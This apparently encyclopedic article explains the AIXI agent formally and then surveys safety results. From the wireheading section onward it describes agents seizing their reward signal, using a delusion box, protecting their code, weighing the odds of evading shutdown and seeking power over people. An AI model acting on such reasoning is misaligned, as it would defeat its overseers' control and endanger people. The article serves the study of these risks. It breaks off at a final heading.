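# Formal results about AIXI and the safety of artificial general intelligence

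## What AIXI is and what can be proved about it

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent in reinforcement learning, the part of artificial intelligence that studies agents which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, learns about them from experience, and always takes the action it expects to bring the most reward in the long run. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers study it because its whole definition fits on one line, so they can prove what such an agent would do, including what it would do wrong.

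Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). The agent combines sequential decision theory, which describes how to act when the probabilities of what may happen are known, with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, which supplies probabilities when they are unknown. The name joins "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi), the symbol for the agent's mixture of possible environments. Hutter offered "strong arguments" that AIXI was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but acknowledged that it was difficult to prove rigorously in what sense this was true. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) gives a full treatment. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) adds results from the next twenty years and algorithms that approximate the agent.

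### The loop of actions, observations and rewards

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from either a human supervisor or a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal.

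The history is the full list of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, from the history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept from the history and the action just taken. The letter μ stands for the true environment, and ν for any environment that might be the true one.

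Reinforcement learning theory usually treats the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the latest observation and action. It often also assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other. AIXI needs neither assumption, so an action at step 1 may still matter at step 1,000, and a mistake may be permanent. The assumptions that remain are mostly technical. Leike takes rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and the sets of actions and percepts to be finite, which helps to guarantee that an optimal policy exists. A more serious assumption is that the agent is outside the environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. That is accurate for a chess program, as Leike notes, but often false for a machine whose own processor is part of the world it acts on.

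### The mixture and the universal prior

The agent does not know μ. In its place AIXI uses a Bayesian mixture, ξ, which is a weighted average of all computable environments (the exact class is slightly wider, for technical reasons):

$$\xi(\text{percepts}\mid\text{actions})=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(\text{percepts}\mid\text{actions})$$

Here w(ν) is the weight of environment ν before any experience. Solomonoff proposed setting these weights with the universal prior, which is defined using a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. Programs are written as strings of zeros and ones. An environment whose shortest program is ℓ bits long gets a weight of roughly 2 to the power −ℓ, which is the chance of producing that program by flipping a coin ℓ times. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments start with most of it, but no computable environment starts with zero.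 Prediction with this kind of mixture is called Solomonoff induction.

Program lengths depend on the choice of machine, and that choice can matter a great deal for an agent that acts. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities that ξ gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than one. Such an assignment is called a semimeasure, and some researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent's experience ends.

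AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule. After each percept, it multiplies every environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the percept, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The new weights are the posterior. Environments that assigned the percept a higher probability gain weight relative to those that assigned it a lower one.

### Value, discounting and the formula

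The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h, is the expected discounted sum of future rewards:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k\, r_k\;\Big|\;h\Big)$$

The discount γₖ is the weight given to the reward at step k. Γₜ is the sum of all discounts from step t onwards, and dividing by it keeps the value between 0 and 1. The most common choice is geometric discounting, where γₖ = γᵏ for a constant γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the total weight, so the agent in effect plans about that far ahead.

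Without discounting, an agent with an unlimited lifetime can postpone reward forever. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, imagines an agent that can take l days of holiday after every √l consecutive days of work, where only holidays bring reward. An agent that knows it has 110 days will work for 10 and rest for 100. With an unlimited lifetime, the same agent can always get more reward by working a little longer first, so it never takes the holiday and its total reward is zero.

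For a lifetime of m steps, and leaving the discount out, AIXI's action at step t is

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum runs over all programs q that print exactly the percepts e₁ to eₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ as input. Each program has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length. The percepts before step t have already happened, so the sum excludes any program that would have printed something else. AIXI learns only by excluding these programs. The bracket to the left of that sum is the total reward in one possible future, from step t until the end of the agent's life.

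The alternating Σ and max signs further left represent the planning. Each Σ averages over the percepts the agent might receive, and each max picks the best action given everything up to that point. They alternate because the agent can adjust its later actions to what it observes. The arg max at the far left returns the first action of the best plan. The formula has the same structure as a chess program's search tree, with chance in place of the opponent. The discounted version multiplies each reward rₖ by γₖ and lets m grow without limit.

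The programs in the formula are deterministic, whereas environments may involve chance. The two descriptions agree, because a program can carry a record of coin flips in its own text, and many such programs together behave like one random environment. In terms of environments, the agent's calculation takes a simpler form, which Leike derives. The value of a policy under the mixture is the average of its values in the separate environments, each with its posterior weight:

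$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid h)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$$

AIXI is a policy that makes this average as large as possible.

### A worked example

Suppose that only two environments are possible. Both contain a lamp and two levers, and the agent will pull one lever, once. Environment A has a 3-bit program, so its prior weight is 1/8. Environment B has a 5-bit program, so its prior weight is 1/32. In A, the lamp shows green one time in eight, the left lever gives a reward of 1, and the right lever gives 0. In B, the lamp is always green, the right lever gives a reward of 1, and the left lever gives 0.

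Before the agent sees that the lamp is green, A is four times as likely as B, and the left lever has the higher expected reward, 0.8.

| Environment | Prior weight | Probability of green | Product | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/32 | 1 | 1/32 | 2/3 |

The left lever now has a value of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3, and the right lever has a value of 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1 = 2/3, so the agent pulls the right lever. If it knew which environment it was in, it could be sure of a reward of 1. Its uncertainty therefore lowers its expected reward by 1/3.

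AIXI's choice depends on how much reward is at stake in each environment as well as how probable each environment is. If the right lever pays only 0.4 in B, its value under the mixture falls to about 0.27. This is less than the left lever's 1/3, so the agent now pulls the left lever, even though B is still twice as likely as A.

### What the theorems establish

If the true environment μ is computable, it is in the mixture, so the sum that makes up ξ includes the term w(μ)μ. The mixture therefore gives the actual course of events at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out what follows for pure prediction. If a predictor's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, then on any data, over any length of time, the mixture's total score is worse than μ's by at most −log w(μ). For an environment with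 weight 1/32, like B above, that is 5 bits. By a companion theorem, the mixture's predictions converge to those of μ with probability one. Sterkenburg points out that the argument needs every candidate to have some positive weight but does not use simplicity as such. This makes it doubtful that the theory vindicates Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as some of its admirers suppose.

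Leike extends the convergence result to agents that act. For any policy and any true environment in the class, the value that the mixture assigns to the policy converges with probability one to the policy's true value. The theorem covers only the policy that the agent follows, and this restriction is necessary. For example, an agent might pull the right-hand lever at every step and receive a reward of 0.6 each time. This history fits both an environment where the left lever always gives 0 and one where it always gives 1. As long as the agent keeps pulling right, both environments assign the same probabilities to everything it sees, so their relative weights never change.

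One pull of the left lever would show whether it is worthless, but if it is, the agent would lose 0.6 in reward. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.9, the test is worthwhile only if the favourable environment holds more than about 13 per cent of the weight. Below that, the agent always pulls right, predicts every reward perfectly, and never learns what reward the left lever would have given. AIXI does explore, but only when it expects the knowledge to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring.

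The other main result is that AIXI has the highest expected reward of any agent, averaged over all computable environments according to their prior weights. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, and add that it does not achieve the highest reward in every individual environment. The result follows almost immediately from the definition of AIXI as a policy that maximises this expected reward.

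No agent can do best in every environment. Hutter gives a pair of environments in which the first action determines whether the agent receives a reward of 1 or 0 at every later step. The environments differ only in which action leads to which reward, so whatever an agent does first, it receives 0 at every later step in one of them.

Acting is harder than predicting in another respect. Suppose only one of N possible actions earns any reward. In the worst case, every agent fails N − 1 times before finding it. If the right action takes 30 bits to describe, N is about a billion, so an agent can fail about a billion times. A pure predictor loses only about 30 bits in total when the truth takes 30 bits to describe. Hutter concludes that no interesting bound on AIXI's errors can depend on the complexity of the environment alone, so the strong guarantees of Solomonoff induction don't simply transfer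 to an agent.

### Why no computer can run it

Any predictor that can learn to predict every computable sequence of zeros and ones must be incomputable. Sterkenburg retells Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument for this. Suppose a program could learn to predict all these sequences. We could then build a new sequence by running the program at each step and writing down a digit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable, because the procedure just described computes it, but the program never learns to predict it, which contradicts the assumption.

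Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that, for the original definition with an infinite horizon, no program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, even if we don't require a way to tell when it has settled. One obstacle is that it is hard to determine whether two actions have exactly the same value. The other is that the original value function counts only futures in which the percepts never stop. Leike and Hutter remove the second obstacle by slightly changing the definition of value, and they avoid the first by asking only for an agent whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. A program can settle on such an agent's actions in this way, but it is far too slow to use.

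Practical approximations are more limited. Hutter's AIXI*tl* considers only programs up to length l and running time t, and its computation time per step is of order t × 2ˡ. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built an agent that randomly sampled possible futures and considered a much smaller class of environments. It learned simple games, including a simplified Pac-Man, on an ordinary desktop computer.

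### Why safety researchers use it, and how strong their claims are

The claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent would seize control of its own reward is hard to assess until someone defines "sufficiently intelligent". Stated about AIXI, it becomes a mathematical claim that someone can prove or refute. Better learning or planning may fix a weak system's misbehaviour, but there is no better planner than AIXI, so its misbehaviour must come from the goal, the prior or the set-up. Researchers can then change one part of the definition, for instance by replacing the reward signal with a fixed utility function, and work out whether the misbehaviour goes away. Genewein and colleagues take a similar approach, using the theory as an upper bound on what superintelligent systems could be. Theorems about AIXI are not enough to establish whether the systems that companies now train resemble it closely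 enough to share its failures.

The claims in this literature come in four grades, and they are easy to confuse. A theorem has a proof from the definitions alone. An example is Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. (A theorem may still say very little: Leike later proved that, in the class of all computable environments, every policy whatsoever is Pareto optimal.)

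A conditional theorem also has a proof, but it rests on an assumption that nobody has proved of real systems. The convergence result is conditional when applied to the real world, because it assumes that the world is computable. Leike finds this assumption plausible on physical grounds, such as the finite amount of information that a finite volume can hold. Sterkenburg thinks it is hard to evaluate. The result is also asymptotic, meaning that it describes predictions as time goes to infinity and gives no time by which they will be good.

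An informal argument gives reasons but no proof. In 2003, Hutter's "main claim", that AIXI is universally optimal, rested on an informal argument that relied on an analogy with sequence prediction. Leike's results on badly chosen priors have since undermined it. A conjecture is a statement that someone thinks is probably true but hasn't proved. For example, Hutter conjectured that an unlimited horizon leads to correct behaviour in a broad class of environments, though that class may have to exclude cases like the holiday example.

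How well a claim is supported can depend on which system it describes. It may be a theorem that AIXI would resist some correction, but inferring from this that a trained neural network would also resist it is at best an informal argument.

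## Why a reward maximiser would take over its reward signal

In AIXI's formula, the reward rₖ is a number that the agent receives as part of its percept. A designer may want that number to indicate whether a robot has cleaned a room, but nothing in the definition refers to the room. If a course of action that leaves the room dirty brings more total reward than cleaning does, AIXI takes it. Researchers call it wireheading when an agent gains reward by taking over the process that produces the reward signal instead of doing the intended task.

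Hutter's 2005 book already raised the possibility that AIXI, or any advanced AI that gets its reward from humans, would manipulate or threaten those humans to get more of it, according to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Hutter's later survey, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), repeats the warning, applied to the agent's teacher, but treats it as unlikely that AIXI would hack its own reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued instead that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, as LessWrong's *Delusion Box* notes. In the simplest version of the argument, from *Embedded Agency* (2019), AIXI's programmers press a button whenever it does something they like. AIXI tries to get control of the button, because that brings more reward than working out what the programmers want.

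### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, put this worry into a form that allows calculation. They split the environment in two. The inner environment is the world that the designers care about. Between it and the agent sits a delusion box, a device that can replace any observation with a different one. The agent's action at each step also has two parts: an ordinary act in the inner environment, and a program for the box to run. If the inner environment sends out the observation oᵉₜ and the box is running the program dₜ, the agent observes

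$$o_t = d_t(o^{e}_t)$$

At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The box represents any shortcut that gives an agent control over its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers reward.

Ring and Orseau then compare four agents that plan as AIXI does but differ in how they weight the future and in their utility function, the rule that gives each history a number.

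| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The reward contained in its observations | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching one goal, judged from its observations, as early as possible | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | The weight of the environments it has ruled out by a set time in the future | Not consistently |

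The reward-maximising agent programs the box to return a reward of 1, the highest possible, at every step. It can leave the rest of each observation alone, so it still sees the world. Before it does this, it has to think it likely enough that a box exists. Write P for that probability, and r̄ for the average reward the agent expects without the box. Using the box brings at least P × 1, even if the agent gets nothing in the case where there is no box. Refusing to use it brings at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes a perfect score in a world without a box. The first amount is larger than the second once

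$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest behaviour earns 0.8 on average, the agent starts using the box by the time it is 83 per cent sure that the box is there. It would usually start when it is less sure than that, because the comparison strongly favours refusal.

Replacing the reward with a goal doesn't help if the agent judges success from its own observations. In Ring and Orseau's set-up, every step of delay halves what the goal is worth. If honest work takes ten steps, and the box can display the appearance of success in three, the agent uses the box once P is above 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1 per cent. (A utility function over the state of the world, instead of over observations, is the usual proposal for avoiding this.)

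The prediction-seeking agent can be right every time if the box shows it a sequence it already knows. Ring and Orseau argue that it will learn about the box before it learns much else. A predictor of this kind makes roughly −log₂ w errors before it settles on a hypothesis with prior weight w. That is about 30 errors for a single environment with weight 2⁻³⁰, but only about 4 for the hypothesis that some box exists, if the environments with a box have a combined weight of 1/16. Once either the prediction-seeking agent or the goal-seeking agent uses the box, it no longer sees the world.

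The knowledge-seeking agent gains by ruling out environments. While the box shows the agent only what the agent programmed it to show, the observations would be the same in every environment that contains a box, so they rule out none of those environments. To find out which one it is in, the agent has to let real observations through.

Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" and "arguments" because they are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. They give short derivations for the claims about the reward-maximising and goal-seeking agents. These derivations hold if the agent has already explored enough to think the box likely, which is a substantial condition because AIXI can stop exploring too early. The claim about the prediction-seeking agent is informal. Ring and Orseau argue for the claim about the knowledge-seeking agent only when the agent plans with full knowledge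 of the true environment. They expect, but don't argue, that an agent that has to learn about its environment would behave similarly.

Ring and Orseau also ask what happens if the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In one special case, the only program that could replace the agent's own is a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets its own reward to 0. The best reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code intact. The box supplies a reward of 1 for as long as the original program is running, so the agent can lose reward only if that program is replaced. Ring and Orseau think this holds more widely, but their argument covers only the special case. If they are right, an agent that has taken over its reward will still act to protect its code.

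### The effect of a longer horizon

The delusion box costs nothing to use, whereas a real one would take time to build. Suppose that honest work pays 0.8 at every step. Building the box takes five steps that pay nothing, and from then on the agent receives 1 at every step. With normalised geometric discounting, honest work has a value of 0.8 whatever the discount factor γ is. The value of the box is

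$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=5}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}=\gamma^{5}$$

This comes to 0.77 with γ = 0.95, so the agent keeps working, and to 0.95 with γ = 0.99, so it builds the box. The agent switches at about γ = 0.956. A longer horizon also makes much slower schemes worthwhile. The agent with γ = 0.99 would build for up to 22 steps without reward, and one with γ = 0.999 would do so for up to about 220.

These figures assume that the scheme is certain to work. Suppose it may fail, and γ = 0.99. If failure only sends the agent back to honest work after the five lost steps, the scheme is worth trying when its chance of success is above 21 per cent. If failure means that the operators switch the agent off for good, the chance must be above 84 per cent. As γ approaches 1, the first threshold falls towards zero, but the second only falls to 80 per cent. The threat of shutdown therefore deters far-sighted agents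 too, as long as the operators would probably catch them, but it does much less to deter an agent capable enough to expect success.

John Aslanides demonstrated wireheading on a small scale in the thesis *AIXIjs* (2017), which comes with software for running scaled-down versions of AIXI. The agent moves around a grid with walls, looking for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile modifies the agent's sensors so that every later percept carries the largest reward the program can safely represent, about 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead. It searched for the dispenser until the modifying tile was within six steps, then went straight to the modifying tile. Afterwards every action brought the same maximum reward, and the agent did nothing useful.

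The demonstration shows how such an agent plans, but not how it would discover the opportunity. The agent headed for the tile before it had ever stood on it, so its model must already have included what the tile does. The enormous reward also makes the choice easier than it would be in the theory, where rewards are at most 1.

### Two models that fit the same past

*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, describes how an agent might discover that it can take over its reward signal. Cohen goes through the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The argument avoids the problem of specifying what we want by assuming an infallible meter, which Cohen calls a magic box, that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films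 the meter, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

Two models of the world explain every reward the agent has received. The reward equals the number on the meter in the distal model, and the number the camera records in the proximal model. If nothing has ever come between the meter and the camera, these numbers have always been the same, so the models' relative weights have not changed.

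More training of the same kind doesn't change this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI that never had the chance to tamper with its reward in training may later reason about that possibility and reinterpret its past rewards as coming from the reward mechanism itself. The paper compares the AI to a bear cub that people train with fish. The training can stop working when the cub grows into a grizzly that understands how strong it is.

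An agent can settle the question by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its program treats whatever the camera records as reward, so its reward will match the number on the paper. This refutes the distal model, and from then on the agent's best plan is to control what the camera records.

The agent decides whether to run the test by the same kind of calculation it would use for an untried lever. Suppose honest work gives a reward of 0.8 per step and the agent gets no reward during the one step the test takes. If the proximal model is right, the agent can get a reward of 1 at every later step. The test is worthwhile if the probability of the proximal model is above 4(1/γ − 1), which is about 4 per cent for γ = 0.99, 0.4 per cent for γ = 0.999 and 0.04 per cent for γ = 0.9999. Under the universal prior, the proximal model has a probability of about 0.1 per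 cent if the only other candidate has a program 10 bits shorter. An agent with γ = 0.9999 would then run the test, while one with γ = 0.999 never would.

Cohen's argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would. Cohen's reason is that many valuable tasks require an agent to work out what earns reward as it goes along, like a player who faces one unfamiliar video game after another. The assumption can fail for a system with a narrow task, which may do well without any such hypotheses.
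2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks out information that is worth the cost. Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents like this, but has also designed one that is an exception.
3. The distal model doesn't start out vastly more plausible than the proximal one. In chess it probably does. "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler model than one that includes a planet, a computer and a physical process that evaluates the game.
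4. Experiments are cheap. This can fail for a short-sighted agent, because even a brief test uses up much of the time it cares about.
5. The agent has some way of gaining enough power to secure its reward against interference. This can fail if its possible actions are restricted enough.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win. The opponents here are the people who would try to stop it.

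Designers might try to make the third assumption fail by showing the agent some false rewards during training and pressing a button to mark them as false. Cohen answers that the proximal model would need only a small change, defining reward as what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Many such measures together might make the proximal model complicated enough for the agent to ignore, and Cohen would like people to investigate this.

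They might also try to make the sixth assumption false by using other advanced AIs as guards. Cohen replies that a guard which maximises reward would take over its own reward if it could, so it has no reason to refuse when a stronger agent offers to secure both their rewards. This seems right for guards that maximise reward, but it doesn't cover guards that want something else.

AIXI satisfies the first two assumptions by definition, since it considers every computable environment and plans perfectly. Whether the third holds depends on program lengths, and so partly on the choice of universal machine. The fourth depends mainly on the discount, and the last two depend on the agent's world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, had already reviewed the arguments that AIXI would seek power over people to intervene in how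 its reward is provided.

The predicted outcome is much worse than a machine that feeds itself high numbers. Cohen told Hear This Idea that an agent which only altered its reward would risk people switching it off the next day, so a far-sighted agent would also have to make sure that nobody could. Even then it would have some use for more resources, because it would build a defence against comets if that raised the probability of maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the result as competition for resources such as energy, which would leave people with none for growing food.

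This argument is informal but states its assumptions explicitly, and several of them are claims about what is likely. Its main advantage is that someone who rejects the conclusion can say which step they reject. Some critics reject the premise that trained systems aim at reward. For systems that do aim at reward, the fifth and sixth assumptions seem to me the hardest to assess, because they depend on how well people could defend themselves.

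Cohen, Hutter and Osborne extend the argument to assistance games, in which a machine tries to help a person whose goal it has to infer from the person's actions. Cohen explains the idea in the interview using inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches human actions and infers the goal behind them. Here too, two models fit the data. In the distal model, people chose their actions to bring about things that are good for them. Those actions also put a record of human behaviour into the machine's memory, and in the proximal model, people chose them for that purpose. A machine that acted on the proximal model would take control of its own memory to make sure that records of human-like actions kept arriving.

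One objection is that this treats human signals too crudely. An assistance game includes a model of the person in which wants cause actions and actions cause records. Under that model, a record the machine forged is no evidence of what anybody wants, so forging it achieves nothing. The proximal model also requires the machine to believe that people act in order to produce entries in a log file. Cohen concedes part of this, saying that the machine may be more likely to find the proximal model implausible from the start than in the case of reward. The dispute is then about whether the third assumption holds, which depends on how firmly the designers build the model of the person into the machine.

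### Agents that seek knowledge instead of reward

Laurent Orseau proposed a different way out in 2011: remove the reward altogether and have the agent seek knowledge. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compare Orseau's first versions with one that Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter published in 2013. One of the early versions, the entropy-seeking agent, has the utility function −log ξ, so it values a history more highly the less probable its mixture ξ considered that history. The 2013 version, the information-seeking agent, values the reduction in its uncertainty about which environment it is in:

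$$u=\mathrm{Ent}(\text{weights before the percept})-\mathrm{Ent}(\text{weights after the percept})$$

Ent stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when one environment has all the weight and 1 when two environments have half each.

In the earlier lamp example, environment A has 80 per cent of the weight and B has 20 per cent before the agent looks at the lamp, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. If the lamp isn't green, B is impossible, and the agent gains all 0.72 bits. If the lamp is green, the weights become 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, and the entropy rises to 0.92 bits. The mixture gives green a probability of 30 per cent, so the expected gain from looking is about 0.45 bits. The expected gain is never negative, even though a single percept can make the agent less certain.

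Leike notes that the two kinds of agent are the same if every environment in the class is deterministic. When chance is involved, they can behave very differently. An entropy-seeking agent gets one bit of surprise from every toss of a fair coin, for ever, while an information-seeking agent gains nothing from further tosses once it knows that the coin is fair. A source of noise can therefore trap an entropy-seeking agent much as the delusion box traps a reward maximiser.

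Aslanides tested this in *AIXIjs* by placing a tile that produced random percepts next to the agent's starting point. Two of the early versions stopped exploring and watched the noise indefinitely, while the information-seeking agent ignored it. In 50 runs of 200 steps each on an ordinary grid, the information-seeking agent explored 98.8 per cent of the grid on average, compared with 86.9 and 72.7 per cent for the other two. These figures come from the more flexible of the two models Aslanides gave the agents. With the other, all three explored less and the gap between them was smaller.

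*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), by Leike and Hutter, cites proofs that both kinds of knowledge-seeking agent are strongly asymptotically optimal in any computable environment that involves no chance. This means that the value each obtains, by its own standard, approaches the best possible over time. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it may stop exploring. Knowledge-seeking agents don't have to weigh exploration against reward, so they have no reason to stop while there is more to learn. The result holds only in the limit and depends on the details of the definition. Leike and Hutter give an example with two environments in which the agent may fail to seek knowledge if it doesn't rescale its semimeasure so that the probabilities add up to one.

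Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it is the only one of their four agents that doesn't deceive itself. But it doesn't do the task we want. In an experiment by Aslanides and colleagues, an information-seeking agent soon found the tile that dispensed reward, but ignored it and kept exploring. By step 440 it had seen more than 90 per cent of the maze.

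A knowledge-seeking agent can do useful work by coincidence. In one of Aslanides's grids, the reward dispenser was also the only source of noise, so the entropy-seeking agents settled on it and collected more reward than the approximation of AIXI did. Aslanides couldn't explain why the AIXI agent did so much worse, and considered a software bug possible but unlikely. In general, though, an informative action need not be useful. The utility function also gives the agent no reason to avoid harming people, so it prefers a dangerous experiment to a safe one if it would learn more about its environment from the dangerous one.

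## Fixed utility functions and agents that can rewrite themselves

Designers could give an agent a particular job by writing it in as a fixed utility function instead of sending the agent rewards. Heinisch develops this approach for AIXI in *Universal agents and utility functions*. It removes the reward button, which the agent and its operators could otherwise fight to control.

Designers must specify a fixed utility function in full before they switch the agent on, whereas a person with a reward button can decide case by case when to press it. A fixed utility function also guarantees nothing on its own, because one possible function adds up the rewards in the history, and an agent with that function is AIXI again. Even a function that refers to the job may give a high value to histories in which the job only looks finished, or the agent may rewrite its own program to replace the function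 with one that is easier to satisfy.

### Observations and the world behind them

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent used the delusion box because its utility depended only on its observations. In the same way, a cleaning robot that scores 1 whenever its camera shows a clean floor can get that score by hanging a photograph of one in front of the lens.

A history also records the robot's actions, so the designers could give 0 to any history in which the robot hangs up a photograph. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, a 2012 post on LessWrong, objects that such a prohibition would have to be perfect, because the agent would exploit any flaw in it. The post proposes scoring worlds instead. Each program q in AIXI's mixture is a candidate for the program that the world runs on, so q and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, including what the agent never observes.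 The new formula is

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m}U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The utility U replaces the total reward and moves inside the sum over programs, so it can differ between two programs that print exactly the same percepts. For example, U can be 0 if the floor behind the photograph is dirty.

According to the post, this removes the danger of wireheading, since U only has to compute what happens in a given program and rate how desirable it is. But nothing in AIXI's definition requires a program to represent a floor. One program might simulate particles, another might simulate rooms and furniture, and a third might generate the camera's pictures directly, with no floor. U has to identify the floor in each program, or return some number where there isn't one. Heinisch calls recognising and describing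 the patterns we value "the really hard question".

### Utility over a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, makes the task smaller by having the agent settle on one model of the world, the most probable one given its history, and then computing utility from that model. If the model is q, and z is one possible history of its internal states, the utility of a history h is

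$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

The internal states can include things that the agent can't currently observe. Hibbard gives the example of an owner whose dogs are out of sight, but who believes they are probably resting in the kitchen. The owner cares about the dogs' happiness and judges it from a mental model instead of from what is in view.

Hibbard gives two small examples of agents that can deceive their own senses but don't. In one, a light keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a new one at random. At each step the agent bets on the light's next setting, and its utility is 1 if the bet is right. It can also override its sensor to produce any reading. If the agent keeps watching the light, it wins three of every four bets for certain and has an even chance on the fourth, so its utility averages 0.875 per step. If it permanently overrides the sensor, it loses track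 of the light and averages 0.5. Faking a reading that matches the bet doesn't raise its utility, because the utility function depends on the light in the model, not on the sensor's reading.

The other example has three on-off variables, two of which the agent can see. The visible pair usually repeats a seven-step cycle, with a 1 per cent chance of disruption at each step. Two on-off variables have only four joint settings, so they can't produce this cycle alone, and an agent looking for the shortest explanation infers the hidden third variable. The agent's utility is 1 whenever its action matches that variable. Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model does not tamper with its sensors, because its estimates would get worse without true readings. After 100 steps without one, its best guess would be right only about 66 per cent of the time.

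Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a proof about a broad class of agents. The result also depends on the world being partly random. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so its utility function gives it no reason to keep its senses clear.

### Finding the right thing in the model

In the hidden-variable example, the designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned any model, so they can't refer to the variable by name. They describe it as the one the agent doesn't observe. After training, exactly one variable in the agent's model fits that description.

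As an example of a real-world goal, Hibbard imagines a utility function that returns 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The designers might supply John Smith's name, address, photographs and recordings, and an algorithm would search the learned model for a matching structure. Hibbard assumes that such an algorithm exists. It would be unnecessary in chess, where the designers can program the whole model in advance, and impossible if they knew nothing about the environment. The physical world falls between these two cases.

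The search can fail because nothing in the model matches, or because several things do. Hibbard says that if nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. The match may also change as the agent revises its model.

A wrong match would be more dangerous than no match. If John Smith's medical record has always agreed with the state of his body, a description based on past examples may fit the record as well as it fits the body. An agent that matched the description to the record would do best by editing the record. The same ambiguity exists between the number on a meter and the number a camera records, but here it affects the description of the goal instead of the reward.

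In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) responds to the worry about bad models by arguing that they would cause much simpler disasters first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die drying their hair. This is a fair reply for models that make false predictions, but the agent that edits the medical record may predict everything correctly, including that the patient will stay ill.

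*Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) lists three conditions for avoiding wireheading in this way. The agent must have some advance knowledge of its environment, which must involve chance; it must have a utility function instead of a reward; and the function must refer to the agent's model. The advance knowledge is the hard part, because it must include a description that picks out the right thing in a model nobody has seen yet.

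### The temptation of an easier goal

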